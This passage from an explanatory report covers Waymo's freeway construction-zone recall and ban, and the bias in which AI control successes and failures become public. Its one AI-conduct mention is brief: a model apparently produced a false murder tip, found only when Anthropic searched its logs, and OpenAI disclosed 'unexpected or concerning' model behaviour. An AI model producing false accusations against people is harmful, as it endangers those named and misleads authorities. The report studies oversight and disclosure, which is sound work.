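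Waymo already knew about a similar problem. In May it had chosen to pause freeway rides, partly to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, of a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a defect that could lead a car to enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed, because the car failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

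Waymo detected the fault, stopped and reported it, but about five months later its cars entered another closure. Waymo owned all the recalled vehicles, so it did not have to wait for customers to bring them in for repair. It is not clear whether the cars in November failed for the reason described in the recall, but the DMV found that the "corrective actions" so far had not prevented "recurring incursions". Monitoring had detected the danger, but the gate for resuming service was apparently too easy to pass.

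Overall, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis ends before the November events.

The ban and the low crash rate are compatible. Waymo says the incident near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The average crash rate over all roads can also be low despite a serious weakness on one kind of road.

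In May, Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, even one failure per million passes would mean an incident about every 100 days. Failures may also come in groups, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. Three human drivers would be less likely to enter the same closure independently.

The case for the ban is that a car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people, and that earlier fixes had not worked. But some passengers will instead travel with human drivers, who have more injury crashes on average. This objection would be stronger if Waymo's figures covered freeways separately. Restricting only freeway driving seems proportionate, since the cars could continue on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety probably comes from.

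The account of the stop is reliable because the DMV's order, Waymo's statements and the federal recall documents are consistent on the main facts. But the DMV did not cite a numerical limit, so other companies cannot tell how many such incidents would make them lose access to freeways.

### Which cases become public

A control that works quietly usually doesn't make the news, unlike a failure or a dramatic stop. If a bank's release gate blocks a biased loan model and the developers fix it within days, nobody outside the bank is likely to hear about it.

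Suppose that in one year, release gates across an industry stop 50 of 55 dangerous systems (91%). Journalists learn about four of the five failures, because people were hurt, but only one of the 50 successes. A reader who counts news stories would conclude that gates fail four times out of five.

Undetected failures create the opposite error, making controls look more effective than they are. If the gates also let through 20 dangerous systems that nobody noticed, they worked in only 50 of 75 cases, or 67%. The false murder tip would probably have gone undetected if Anthropic had not searched its logs, because the police did not know about it. News reports alone therefore can't establish whether controls work more or less often than they seem to.

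Disclosure rules and habits also affect which cases become public. Journalists could examine Smart Check because a city has to answer public records requests, but a private insurer that dropped a similar model could keep its reasons private. AI companies that search hardest for incidents and publish the most may look the least safe. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic's report followed in October. A competitor that published nothing might have had fewer incidents or might not have looked for them.

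Planned inspections reduce this bias because the inspector chooses the systems before knowing the results and publishes passes as well as failures. The three Dutch algorithms that met the basic requirements would never have made the news without the inspection. The Court would have to sample systems at random from a complete list to estimate how common such passes are, but in 2024 the Dutch register contained only about one in 20 of the government's AI systems.
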